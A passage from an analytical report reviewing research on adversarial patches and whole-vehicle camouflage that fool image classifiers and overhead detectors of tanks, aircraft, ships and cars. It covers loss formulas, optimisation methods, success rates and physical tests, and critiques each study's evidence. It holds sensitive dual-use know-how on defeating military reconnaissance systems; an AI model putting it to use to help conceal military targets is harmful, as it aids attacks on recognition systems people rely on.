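The results above come from the largest and strongest patch that Yang and colleagues tried. It covers 0.6 of the area and changes pixels by up to 60 levels, almost a quarter of the 255 steps between black and white. They tested VGG-based patches at six sizes and six strengths. In this selection, the first figure is the share of pictures still labelled correctly and the second is the share labelled "car":

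| Area covered | Up to 10 levels | Up to 30 levels | Up to 60 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.1% / 0.0% | 46.3% / 0.0% | 42.7% / 0.2% |
| 30% | 48.1% / 0.1% | 40.1% / 0.7% | 27.7% / 6.2% |
| 60% | 47.3% / 0.0% | 26.6% / 9.5% | 6.0% / 42.5% |

A faint patch covering a tenth of the picture is enough to halve the classifier's accuracy. Making the classifier give the label the attacker wants is harder and requires a patch that is both large and strong. At half the strength, even the largest patch gets fewer than one picture in ten labeled as a car.

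One large circle also works better than several small ones. When Yang and colleagues split the large circle into four with the same total area and strength, the share of cars fell from 42.5 to 24.3 per cent. This makes it harder to fit an effective pattern around wheels, hatches and gun barrels.

Dutta and Zhang achieved higher success rates with much smaller changes to the picture. Their patches covered 14 per cent of each picture and made VGG-16 label it "toaster" in 99.1 per cent of cases and ResNet-50 in 99.5 per cent. Another method they tested, which could change pixel values by at most 16 levels, still succeeded in 96.5 and 97.8 per cent of cases respectively. But their task was easier, because they computed a separate patch for each picture and scored it only on the model they had computed it for.

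The study's overall score makes the weak patches look better than they are, because half of its weight goes to how little the patch distorts the picture. By the published formula, a patch that changed nothing would score about 0.51, while the best patch scores 0.70. Many of the fainter ResNet-based patches score below 0.51, so they rank lower than an unaltered picture.

### Scoring on the model attacked

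Transferability, a patch's ability to fool models it wasn't designed to attack, matters most in the field, but the study can't measure it because the joint classifier always includes the attacked model. Yang and colleagues also don't say how the joint classifier combines the two models' outputs, so the 6.0 per cent figure could mean very different things.

With faint patches, the joint accuracy was 48.1 per cent, almost exactly half of 95.7 per cent. The joint figure may therefore be an average of the two models' accuracies, with VGG-16 wrong on nearly every picture and ResNet-50 hardly affected. If so, the 6.0 per cent for the large VGG-based patch means that ResNet-50 was right on at most 12 per cent of the pictures, and the patch transferred very well. But the joint classifier may instead add up the two models' scores. A confident wrong answer from VGG-16 could then outweigh a correct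 one from ResNet-50, and the patch might have hardly transferred at all. Separate results for each model would show how well it transferred.

Tests suggest that a patch rarely produces its intended label on a network it was not computed on. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used three networks together to compute ten patches, each designed to produce a different wrong label and covering about 5 per cent of the picture. Those three networks gave the intended label in 26 to 61 per cent of cases. The rate was 2 to 11 per cent on three other ordinary networks, and half a per cent or less on three with adversarial training. The patches still caused errors on the unseen ordinary networks, where accuracy fell by about 20 to 28 percentage points.

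Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tried the same ten patches on more networks, including the two types that the launch-vehicle academy used. On VGG-16, accuracy fell from 78.3 to 46.5 per cent, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label in 11.7 per cent of cases. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 82.7 to 60.9 per cent, and the chosen label came up in 7.0 per cent of cases. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that relates every part of a picture to every other part, accuracy fell only from 85.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the chosen label came up in 0.7 per cent of cases. When Kumar and Agarwal degraded the patched pictures by adding noise, the chosen label came up more often on VGG-16, in about 39 per cent of cases.

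These patches were much smaller than the academy's, and a patch twelve times the size would probably transfer better. Newer networks are not reliably safe either. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches designed for older, convolutional networks fooled four transformers at rates from 40 to over 99 per cent, and suggests that the rates differed because of how each transformer was pre-trained. Still, the academy chose two older networks, so its results are a poor guide to how a patch would perform against a modern reconnaissance system.

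### From an image file to a painted surface

Yang and colleagues added the patch to image files, without printing or painting anything, and did the same in a further test on a ship detector.

Brown and colleagues replaced part of the picture completely, as a sticker does. The academy's formula instead adds the patch to the picture, so the target remains visible underneath and each pixel becomes somewhat brighter or darker. The same patch therefore produces different colours on a dark green tank and on a white airliner. A painter would have to work out the colours again for each surface, and they would be right only in similar light.

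The patch's size is a bigger problem. A classifier doesn't draw a box around the target, so the share of 0.6 presumably refers to the whole picture, including the sky, sea or ground around the vehicle, which a crew can't paint. In a square picture, a circle that large is 87 per cent as wide as the picture. If it has to stay inside the frame, it can move only about 6 per cent of the picture's width in each direction from the centre, so the method's "random place" is always close to the middle.

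The loop also does little to prepare the patch for a camera. According to *AdvScene* (2026), designers of physical patches commonly simulate changes of scale, perspective and brightness while they compute the pattern, and restrict it to colours that a printer can reproduce. The academy's loop varies only position and rotation. When Dutta and Zhang printed patches that they had not adapted for printing, the average success rate fell to 70 per cent, from more than 99 per cent for the digital versions. There is no such figure for the academy's patch on a model tank or a real one.

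## Can aircraft and ships be hidden from detectors overhead?

Software needs a detector to find targets in drone or satellite pictures, but Yang and colleagues aimed their patches at classifiers, except in one test on ships. Other Chinese researchers have worked on fooling detectors, mostly with aircraft as the target.

### Why a detector is harder to fool

To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to spoil one answer per picture, whereas a detector scores thousands of possible boxes. YOLOv3, for example, lays three grids over a picture 416 pixels wide, with 13, 26 and 52 cells to a side, and proposes three boxes for each cell, or 10,647 in all. Each box gets a score for each label and an objectness score, which rates how likely the box is to contain any object. When several boxes above the confidence threshold overlap on one object, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with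 the highest confidence and deletes the rest.

A deleted box can replace the reported one if a pattern lowers only the reported box's confidence. Suppose three boxes lie over a parked aircraft with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.4. The detector reports the first. If a pattern lowers only that box's confidence to 0.1, the detector reports the aircraft using the second box. To hide the aircraft, the pattern has to bring all three below 0.4.

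A typical objective for computing such a pattern comes from Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. They work at Northwestern Polytechnical University, and their funding came from the national science foundation and a general fund for universities. Their program changes the patch to make this sum as small as possible:

L = L_obj + α · L_tv + β · L_nps

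L_obj is the average objectness of everything the detector still reports. Earlier methods lowered only the highest objectness score in each picture, and Lian and colleagues say that using the average makes the computation faster and the patches stronger. They left out the label scores because lowering the score for "aircraft" tends to raise the score for something else. L_tv, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring dots of the pattern. It is included to favour smooth patterns, because a camera blurs sharp changes. L_nps measures how far each dot's colour is from the nearest colour that a printer can produce. The weights were α = 2.5 and β = 0.01.

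### How many pixels a patch gets

The sharpest commercial satellite images show about 0.3 m of ground per pixel. At that resolution, a 30 m aircraft spans 100 pixels and a square 3 m patch on it spans only 10. The patch covers 100 pixels, or 1 per cent of the 10,000 in a square box around the aircraft. In images from a drone camera that resolves 5 cm per pixel, the same patch would be 60 pixels across.

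Fine detail disappears first. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for how much of it the camera can record:

ρ = R · g / s

R is the number of dots across the pattern, s is its width in metres and g is the metres of ground per pixel. The result, ρ, is the number of dots along one side of a pixel. When ρ is above two, the sensor averages the detail away. Lian and colleagues used patterns of 50 by 50 dots. On a 3 m patch seen at 0.3 m per pixel, ρ is 50 × 0.3 / 3 = 5, so each pixel blends 25 dots into one colour. The patch would have to be 7.5 m wide to bring ρ down to two.

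A coarser pattern need not be much less effective than a finer one. When Lian and colleagues compared patterns of 50 and 150 dots a side, the coarser one did better against some detectors and worse against others, and the difference was usually small. They chose 50 because they expected simple patterns to lose less detail when printed and photographed.

The other solution is to enlarge the patch. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) describes an early attack, Patch-Noobj, that stretches one patch to suit the size of each aircraft. This takes no effort on a computer, but on an airfield every type of aircraft needs a separate print, and a small aircraft may have no flat surface large enough for one.

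Shrestha and colleagues, who work in Thailand and Australia, built these limits into the computation and tested the results on vehicles. Across four detectors, the computed decal raised the share of vehicles missed by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with a control decal of the same size. Most of the apparent success came from putting any object on the roof. They found no effect in a test with printed decals, but the test was too small to rule out the 12 per cent success rate their simulation had predicted.

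### Patterns on the aircraft

Lian and colleagues trained ten detectors on DOTA, a public collection of 2,806 aerial images, and computed their patches on a smaller one called RSOD. They took whatever each detector found in the untouched pictures as 100 per cent, and measured the average precision that remained after they had added patches to the image files. Random-noise patches served as a control for simply covering part of the aircraft. In this selection of eight detectors, each computed patch faces the detector it was made for:

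| Detector | Noise patch on aircraft | Computed patch on aircraft | Computed patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 60.7% |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

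The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 87.86 percentage points, is the difference between the noise patch and the computed patch on YOLOv2, a 2017 detector that was by far the easiest to fool. The best result for a patch made on one detector and tested on another, a drop of 85.48 points, was also against YOLOv2. On the largest YOLOv5 model, the computed patch caused a drop only 23 points larger than noise did, even though the attackers had full access to the model.

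In a limited physical test, Lian and colleagues photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs into an aerial image, and the detector then missed some of the aircraft completely. They also photographed model aircraft with patches from several angles and distances. They report success for most of the targets but give examples rather than a success rate.

By 2026 the patterns had become much simpler. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from Beijing University of Chemical Technology, puts four plain-coloured squares on each aircraft. If each square needs two numbers for its position and three for its colour, the computer has only 20 numbers to find, compared with 7,500 for a colour pattern of 50 by 50 dots. The smaller search makes a black-box attack practical, because the attacker can work by trial and error from just the boxes and confidence scores that the detector returns.

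The search first slides a coloured square across the aircraft and notes where the detector's confidence falls most. It then looks for good combinations near those places by differential evolution, a method that improves a whole population of candidate solutions together:

v = x₁ + F · (x_best − x) + F · (x₂ − x₃)

Here x is the candidate due for replacement, x_best is the best one so far, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are other candidates, two of them picked at random to keep the search varied. F sets the size of the step. The program mixes the new candidate v with the old one, tests the mixture on the detector and keeps it if the aircraft become harder to detect. When a mixture helps with one aircraft in the picture and hurts with another, the program can keep just the part that helped.

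The test used 100 images from DIOR, another public collection, showing 407 aircraft about 30 to 300 pixels across. The coloured squares cut the average precision of YOLOv5u, an updated YOLOv5, from 0.98 to 0.15, while squares of random noise left it at 0.97. When Guo and colleagues retested the 2022 patches on the same images, YOLOv5u's average precision was 0.32. Faster R-CNN's fell from 0.96 to 0.02 against the coloured squares when the program searched the whole aircraft.

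Guo and colleagues also cut squares from coloured paper, stuck them on four alloy model airliners and photographed the models with a fixed camera. YOLOv5u missed all four, even though the colours had shifted a little and the squares were slightly out of place, so the attack tolerates some error. But the trial was small, with only four models and one camera position.

Plain squares would be easy to paint on a real aircraft, but the program worked out a separate set for each aircraft in each picture by making many queries to a detector that a ground crew would not have. The positions of the squares, though, may carry over from one aircraft to another. On 306 twin-engine jets, the sensitive places clustered on the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage, and they were much the same for all three detectors. When the program confined three of the four squares to those places, the attack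 still hid 75 per cent of the jets from YOLOv5u and 99 per cent from Faster R-CNN. The program still chose the colours separately for each picture.

### Patterns on the ground

The ground around a parked aircraft has far more room for a patch than its wings do. In the table above, a patch beside the aircraft did about as well as one on it, or better, against six of the eight detectors, including all three YOLOv5 models. Detectors learn from whole scenes, and an aircraft usually stands on plain concrete.

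In *CBA* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues at the same university took this further. They photographed a model aircraft on a black background, cut out its outline, and had the computer change only the area around it. The aircraft then stands on the finished pattern and needs no paint. During the computation, they placed the patterns, each with an aircraft in the middle, next to other aircraft in aerial images, so that the program would learn to hide both the aircraft on the patterns and those nearby.

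For the physical test, the researchers used an office laser printer and 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale, and ran 20 detectors on the photographs. Without a pattern, the detectors' average confidences ranged from 0.71 to almost 1. When the pattern had been made for them, ten detectors found none of the 18 aircraft, counting any detection with a confidence of at least 0.2. The other ten still found some, with average confidences of up to 0.44.

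The pattern made for YOLOv5n also hid every model from seven other detectors, including Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet. YOLOv5m was less affected, scoring 0.39 with the pattern and 0.90 without it. A pattern made for YOLOv2 hardly transferred, perhaps because a weak detector gives the program little to learn from. YOLOv3 still scored 0.88 against it, almost the same as with no pattern.

Printing a pattern normally weakens the attack, but here the attack was weaker in the digital test. In image files, the pattern left YOLOv2 with 63 per cent of its average precision and YOLOv5n with 51 per cent. The two tests use different measures, but the pattern's position probably explains more of the difference. It lay beside the aircraft in the image files but underneath in the tabletop test.

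Lian and colleagues also printed their 2022 patches for comparison. In computer tests, a patch beside the aircraft had cut the average precision of YOLOv5n to 39 per cent. In print, it lowered that detector's average confidence only from 0.82 to 0.76. The older patches still had little effect when the team gave them the same size and position as the new ground pattern. This is good evidence that the new pattern's effect came from its specific design and not just from a busy background.

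A South Korean test with real cars found a similar gap between digital and printed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed three cars from a height of 40 m and from a drone at 60 m, and ran YOLOv3 on more than 7,000 frames. In image files, strips around the car cut the detector's objectness score by 86 per cent and a patch on the roof cut it by 73 per cent. When printed, the roof patch worked better than the strips, cutting the score by 66 to 80 per cent, while the strips cut it by 57 per cent in one trial and 25 per cent in another. The strips were only 20 cm wide, which may be too thin for the camera to pick up, whereas the Chinese pattern filled the ground around the aircraft.

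A larger pattern therefore helps, but it has drawbacks. At 1:400 scale, a 60 m airliner is 15 cm long and the pattern fits on a sheet of paper. At full scale the pattern would be a square about 60 m on each side, half the area of a football pitch, and the aircraft would have to park on exactly the right spot. At 0.3 m per pixel the square would span 200 pixels, so it would keep much more of its detail than a 3 m patch, but it would also be very easy to see. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested 24 patches meant to hide cars, vans, buses and trucks, and found the patches on average 24 per cent more detectable than the vehicles. An enemy could train a detector to look for such patterns and use them to locate the targets.

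Newer Chinese studies address parts of this problem. Woo and Lee describe one study that adjusts a patch for the difference between its digital and physical appearance, and another that balances the strength of a background pattern against its area. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2025), by Peng, Chen and colleagues at Beihang University, lists "visual harmony" among its keywords, which suggests a pattern designed to match its surroundings.

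### Ships

Few Chinese studies look at hiding ships from optical detectors. In an additional test, Yang and colleagues at the launch-vehicle academy put their patches on pictures from HRSC2016, a public set of overhead ship images, and ran YOLOv5 on them. Each patch covered less than 2 per cent of the box around a ship. For a ship 150 m long and 20 m wide in a tightly drawn box, that is at most 60 square metres, or a square with sides of just under 8 m.

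The patches cut mean average precision from 0.397 to 0.168. This is a large relative drop for such small patches, but the detector was already poor. It found only 33.7 per cent of the ships before the patches were added, and 16.2 per cent after. Precision fell from 52.2 to 26.9 per cent. For every 100 ships, the detector would have drawn about 65 boxes before the attack, 31 of them wrong, and about 60 afterwards, 44 of them wrong. The patches seem to have replaced correct boxes with false ones more than they reduced the number of boxes.

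Part of the weakness comes from the strict confidence threshold of 0.7. Yang and colleagues also report no control with random patches, so merely covering the target could account for some of the drop.

*Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), from Henan University and a national laboratory for aircraft control at Beihang, reports a better-controlled test on the same pictures. The dataset, HRSC2016, contains 1,061 images with 2,976 ships, and the team left out the smallest ships so that each one had room for a patch. Without patches, their three YOLOv5 detectors had an average precision of 95 to 97 per cent after training and 99 per cent in the table of attack results. The computed patches reduced this to between 31 and 39 per cent. Random patches left it at 88 to 93 per cent, so covering part of the ship explains little of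 the drop.

The new idea was to vary the brightness, blur and rain only on the ship while computing the patch. Varying the whole picture can cause false detections in the background that are unrelated to the patch, and the program then tries to correct for them. Limiting the changes to the ship raised the attack success rate from 42 to 54 per cent on the medium-sized model but made no difference on the smallest. A patch made for the medium model also worked on the other two, with success rates of 38 and 50 per cent, but all three are versions of the same detector, so this is a weak test of transferability.

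Like Yang and colleagues, they did no physical test. They found ships harder to hide than objects in everyday photographs, because a patch is small compared with a ship and misses many of the features the detector relies on. There is little other research on hiding ships. *CamoNet* (2023), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presents a camouflage network for overhead images and mentions ships, along with aircraft, as objects that detectors look for. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) cites *ShipCamou* (2024), on hiding ships from optical detectors. Norwegian researchers had worked on hiding naval vessels several years earlier.

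At sea, the type of sensor may matter more than the camouflage pattern. According to *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024), research on finding ships with AI relies mainly on satellite radar and secondarily on optical images. Attacking radar images is a separate technique.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), an American study of small uncrewed boats, compared computed patterns with ordinary disguise, though its cameras were on the shore rather than overhead. The patterns, applied as patches on the hull, prevented detection in at most 29 per cent of attempts and never made the software mistake an attacking boat for a harmless one. A physical disguise could get past both the camera and a radar check for the boat's presence. But when boats disguised as pleasure craft headed straight for their target at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were closing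 in flagged 94 to 95 per cent of them.

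## How is a vehicle patterned to fool AI from every angle?

Cameras above an aircraft on the ground all see much the same surface, but within a minute a low-flying drone may see the front, side and back of a tank on a road. A pattern that works from only one of these directions gives little protection, so Chinese researchers have turned from flat patches to patterns that cover the whole vehicle.

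### Why a flat patch fails

A metre-wide patch on a car door appears at its full width only to a camera directly opposite. It looks half a metre wide from 60 degrees to the side and 17 cm wide from 80 degrees, and a camera straight ahead of the car cannot see it. Roof patches have the same problem with low cameras. From 10 degrees above the horizontal, a metre of roof looks only 17 cm long, so few pixels record the detail.

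The usual way of computing patches makes this worse. Duan, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* that designers paste the patch into flat pictures, where the program can rotate or shrink it but never tilts it with the object. Because the computation doesn't include slanted views of the pattern, the pattern tends to fail when seen from an angle.

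Covering the car with copies of one patch is a partial remedy. CAMOU, a method from a US Army-linked study, did this in 2018. In a later simulator test, YOLOv5 still found 74 per cent of cars with CAMOU's pattern, compared with 92 per cent of unpatterned ones. A copy that wraps round a wing or the edge of a bonnet no longer looks like the pattern the program computed.

### Computing one pattern for the whole surface

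The computation starts with a 3D model of the vehicle, like those in computer games. The mesh gives its shape as many small flat faces. The texture is a flat picture, like the printed sheet for a paper model, that gives each face its colour. A program called a renderer turns the two into the image that a camera would take from a given place in a given light. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a camera angle, a distance, the lighting and a background at random.
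2. Render the vehicle with the current texture and place it on the background.
3. Run the recognition model on the image and calculate the loss.
4. Trace the loss back through the model and the renderer to each dot of the texture, and change the dots to lower it.

The fourth step needs a differentiable renderer. In an ordinary renderer, a dot near the edge of a door is either visible or hidden, and the sudden jump between the two gives the program no slope to follow. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a differentiable renderer that replaces such jumps with gradual transitions, so that a small change in the texture always causes a small change in the image.

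In slightly simplified notation, Duan and colleagues look for the texture

c* = argmin E[ J( l( R(m, c; e) ), y* ) ]

Here m is the mesh, c is the texture, and e is one set of conditions, such as the camera angle and brightness. R is the renderer, l stands for the raw scores the classifier gives the rendered image, and y* is the label the attacker wants. J is the loss, E is its average over all the conditions, and argmin selects c*, the texture with the lowest average loss.

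J is the negative logarithm of the share that the softmax gives to the wanted label. In the toy example from the first section, the share for "car" rose from 4.2 to 73.6 per cent, which lowers J from 3.17 to 0.31. The logarithm adds a large penalty when a pattern fails badly from any one direction. Suppose one pattern gets a share of 99 per cent from the front and 1 per cent from the side, while another gets 50 per cent from both. The share averages 50 per cent for both patterns, but the average J is 2.31 for the first and 0.69 for the second, so the program chooses the second.

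*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes two obstacles to reaching a low average. Different viewing angles can require opposite changes to the same part of the texture, for example when a darker bonnet would help from the front and a lighter one from the side. The number of dots that receive a useful correction also varies with distance.

### From part of the car to all of it

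An early Chinese attempt, *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), covered only a car's roof, bonnet and doors. The six researchers, all at Beihang University, based their pattern on a picture of a smiling face. Their method, DAS, uses an attention map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's answer. Different models tend to rely on similar parts of an object, so DAS breaks up and weakens the marked areas on the car. The researchers hoped the pattern would then also fool models they had not used to compute it.

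Later that year, *FCA* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2021) extended the pattern to the whole car except the glass, tyres and lights. The first author, Wang Donghua, was at Zhejiang University, a civilian institution. The other seven worked at the Defense Innovation Institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The team optimised the pattern to lower three of a detector's outputs together: how well its box fits the car, its objectness score and its score for "car".

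They computed the pattern on YOLOv3 and tested it on four other detectors, using the same 3,000 simulator pictures as the Beihang team. They also stretched DAS over the whole car for comparison. For the physical test, they stuck printed patterns on a toy car and took 144 photographs from eight directions with a phone. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each detector found the car:

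| Detector | No pattern | DAS | DAS, whole car | FCA | Toy car, no pattern | Toy car, FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.1 | 72.6 | 60.5 | 32.1 | 100 | 65.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0 | 62.1 | 51.4 | 34.0 | 88.9 | 24.3 |
| SSD | 81.5 | 65.8 | 49.9 | 28.7 | 78.5 | 29.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 30.8 | 96.5 | 29.2 |

In the simulator, full coverage accounts for only 30 to 46 per cent of FCA's lead over DAS. The rest probably comes from the loss function, since FCA attacks a detector's output, while DAS attacks a map designed to explain classifiers. On the toy car, FCA worked about as well as in the simulator against three detectors and much worse against YOLOv5.

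A rival team got weaker results from the same pattern. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) printed FCA for a 1:24 model Audi Q5, and it lowered YOLOv5's average precision only from 0.995 to 0.862. Teams that promote a new method have little reason to get the best out of an old one, which may have weakened FCA's results here and DAS's results in the earlier comparison with FCA.

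FCA's results by distance also need careful interpretation. In rendered images with plain backgrounds, its success rate against YOLOv5 was between 69 and 92 per cent at a distance of 10 units, depending on the direction, and 100 per cent from nearly every direction at 20 units. These rates exclude images in which the detector missed the car even without the pattern. At long range, the detector could barely find many of the remaining cars even without the pattern, so almost any change could make it miss them.

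### Adv-Camou: choosing the wrong label

FCA is an untargeted attack. Duan and colleagues attempted a targeted one, which had to fool a classifier from every direction. Six of the eight researchers worked at institutions of the PLA's ground force: the Army Military Transportation University's campus in Zhenjiang and the Army Engineering University in Nanjing. The other two, He Zhengyun and Zhang Song, were at Hunan University of Technology and the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, respectively. The researchers say they chose a vehicle because of its importance for self-driving cars, and they present the work as a contribution to secure recognition and privacy, without naming a military use.

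The Adv-Camou method wraps a jeep in a pattern meant to make classifiers label it "tractor" or "traffic light". The researchers required a specific label because a classifier may mislabel the jeep even without the pattern. The standard training set has so many types of car that classifiers easily confuse them, and a rendered picture may confuse a classifier because it differs from a photograph. A jeep labeled "traffic light" is therefore much better evidence that the pattern caused the error.

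While computing the pattern, the program turns the jeep to any angle, varies its distance and background colour, and halves or doubles the brightness. It also shifts the colours to allow for printing errors. The loss uses a weighted sum of the raw scores from four classifiers, to make the pattern more likely to fool other classifiers.

Duan and colleagues rendered 240 pictures of each design in a virtual city with streets, buildings and trees. The pictures were taken from free viewpoints, half in bright light and half in dim. Every classifier recognised the unpatterned jeep in all 240 of its pictures. For comparison, the team also covered the jeep with photographs of the target object or with one of two kinds of computed patch, RP2 (a sticker method) and Adv-Patch (the method behind the toaster sticker). The table averages the results over bright and dim scenes. Inception-v3 is one of the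 four classifiers used in the computation, and the other columns cover three that were not.

| Design | Inception-v3, "tractor" | Inception-v3, "traffic light" | Unseen models, "tractor" | Unseen models, "traffic light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| RP2 patches | 58% | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Adv-Patch | 57% | 4% | 22% | 8% |
| Adv-Camou | 82% | 31% | 55% | 27% |

The abstract reports a gain of "more than 25%" over stitched patches, meaning percentage points. Across all the published results, Adv-Camou's success rate averages 44.9 per cent, more than double the 19.1 per cent for the better of the two patch methods.

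Duan and colleagues also report that Adv-Camou outperforms DAS, but their figures only partly support this. DAS caused errors in 47 per cent of cases on average, slightly more than Adv-Camou's 45 per cent, although DAS is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

The object's shape limits which false label a pattern can produce. A jeep has wheels like a tractor, which probably explains why "tractor" worked about twice as often as "traffic light". When the tractor pattern failed to produce "tractor", the classifier's label was sometimes "lawn mower", "plough" or "harvester". On a shipping container and a drum, which have no wheels, "traffic light" worked better than it had on the jeep and "tractor" mostly worked worse. The team tested no tracked vehicle, so the results don't show how well "tractor" would work on a tank.

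Lighting also affected the results, with "tractor" working better in bright scenes and "traffic light" usually working better in dim ones. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the training images, which mostly show tractors by day but often show traffic lights at night. When obstacles hid parts of the jeep, the attack usually stayed as strong or became stronger, perhaps because the obstacles also hid the wheels.

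The commercial test used Clarifai, an American image-recognition service whose model the team could not inspect. Out of 100 pictures of the jeep with the tractor pattern, Clarifai labelled 42 "tractor" with high confidence, which is a good result against an unknown model. But Clarifai can give one picture several labels, because its scores do not have to add up to 100 per cent, and the team does not report whether it still labelled the jeep "car" or "vehicle". The team also gives no Clarifai result for the plain jeep.

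For the physical test, the team 3D-printed the jeep with the tractor pattern, put it on a turntable and filmed five videos with a phone. Inception-v3 classified the jeep as a tractor in 1,410 of 2,122 frames, or 66 per cent. (The paper gives the total as 2,126, but its figures for the five videos add up to 2,122.) The rate ranged from 58 to 72 per cent between videos. The study reports no physical result for an unseen classifier, where the simulated success rate was much lower. Neighbouring frames of a video are also nearly identical, so the 2,122 frames provide much less evidence than the same number of independent photographs would.

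### The side of the vehicle

In 2026, Liu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, found a weakness in the older whole-vehicle patterns. They tested several patterns in a simulator from 36 directions, at distances of 5 to 40 m and angles of up to 50 degrees above the horizontal. DAS, FCA and most of the others worked well from the front, the back and high up, but much less well from the side at a low angle, which is how a roadside camera would see a passing vehicle.

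Their explanation is that the program finds an effective pattern for compact areas such as the front and back but leaves the large side panels weak. Liu and colleagues counter this by blanking out random blocks of the texture during the computation, so that the program cannot rely on a few strong spots. Without the blanking, the success rate was 6 to 7 percentage points lower.

A second correction protects the pattern on parts of the car that the camera cannot see. The loss usually includes a smoothing term, which acts on the whole texture in every round, while the attack only corrects the visible side. The smoothing therefore gradually erases the pattern on the far side. Liu and colleagues froze the hidden dots until they came back into view, which added another 9 to 10 points.

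The simulated success rate was 77 to 82 per cent, depending on the group of detectors, when the computation included both corrections and four detectors. On a 1:18 model car covered in printed film, it was 66 to 73 per cent. An attack counts as a success here if the detector's confidence falls below 50 per cent, so a user who accepted less certain detections would still find some of these cars. The team also put the pattern on a sports car and a minibus without recomputing it. It still worked in the examples they show, but they give no success rate.

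### Looking ordinary to people

Duan and colleagues did not limit Adv-Camou's colours, reasoning that people recognise a solid object by its shape, so a strange texture hardly matters. That may be true of recognising a jeep, but garish colours also make it easier to notice. The team lists a more natural look as future work.

Five of the eight FCA researchers, four at the Academy of Military Science and one at Zhejiang University, had already tried to combine the two aims. In *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) designed patterns for a human figure in a winter valley, a forest and a desert, which they describe as common scenes in real military applications. Their program first matches the figure's colours to the scene, as ordinary camouflage does, then changes the texture to defeat YOLOv3 while keeping it close to the matched colours.

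They measured natural appearance by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the figure and those of the scene. A lower number means a better match. Each cell gives the attack success rate against YOLOv3, then the MSE:

| Scene | No camouflage | Colour matching only | Colour matching and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter valley | 0% / 858 | 27% / 252 | 75% / 327 |
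| Forest | 0% / 729 | 31% / 169 | 76% / 299 |
| Desert | 0% / 1,377 | 70% / 118 | 90% / 525 |

The middle column shows the results for colour matching alone, a comparison that most studies of adversarial camouflage leave out. In the desert, colour matching alone hid the figure from YOLOv3 in 70 per cent of the pictures. The attack added 20 percentage points but more than quadrupled the colour difference, a poor trade-off if people are also looking. In the winter valley, it added 47 percentage points with a much smaller loss of similarity.

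When Sun and colleagues gave more weight to natural colours, the attack became weaker, and they call natural colouring and attack strength contradictory aims. Limiting the attack to part of the body also improved the appearance. Their figure has 1,840 faces, and in one scene 800 well-chosen faces fooled the detector slightly more often than 1,600 random ones. They did no physical test.

Unusually, the Beihang team that developed DAS tested its camouflage on people. The 106 participants rated rendered cars for naturalness from 1 to 10. DAS scored 60.4 per cent and three other methods scored 40 to 43 per cent, though the paper does not explain how the team converted the ratings into percentages. Only half of the participants picked the right label for the DAS car from a list, and fewer did so for the other designs. The team tested how odd the cars looked to people already looking at them, which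 is easier than testing how soon people would spot them in a landscape.

Keeping the pattern close to the smiling face weakened the attack only slightly. The Beihang team compared the finished pattern with one computed without the term that maintains this resemblance. The term raised the structural similarity to the original car from 0.69 to 0.76, where 1 means identical, and raised the four classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. When the team used the term without the attack, the decorated car still lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 60 per cent and ResNet-152's from 74 to 48, but raised that of the other two. Any unusual decoration might therefore produce some of the finished pattern's effect.

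Li and colleagues measured the price for vehicles in three landscapes. Four of the five worked at Northwestern Polytechnical University and the fifth, Liang Xinkai, at a Beijing laboratory for complex system control. They generate the texture with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, and add a concealment term to the loss:

L = (1/N) Σ [ (T − u_l)² + (T − u_h)² ]

T is the colour of one dot of the texture and N is the number of dots. The values u_l and u_h are the lower and upper ends of a band around the average background colour. The band is supposed to leave room for natural variation, but the formula as printed pulls every dot towards the average colour, however wide the band is. If the average is a and the band reaches t on either side, the expression in brackets equals 2(T − a)² + 2t², where t only adds a constant.

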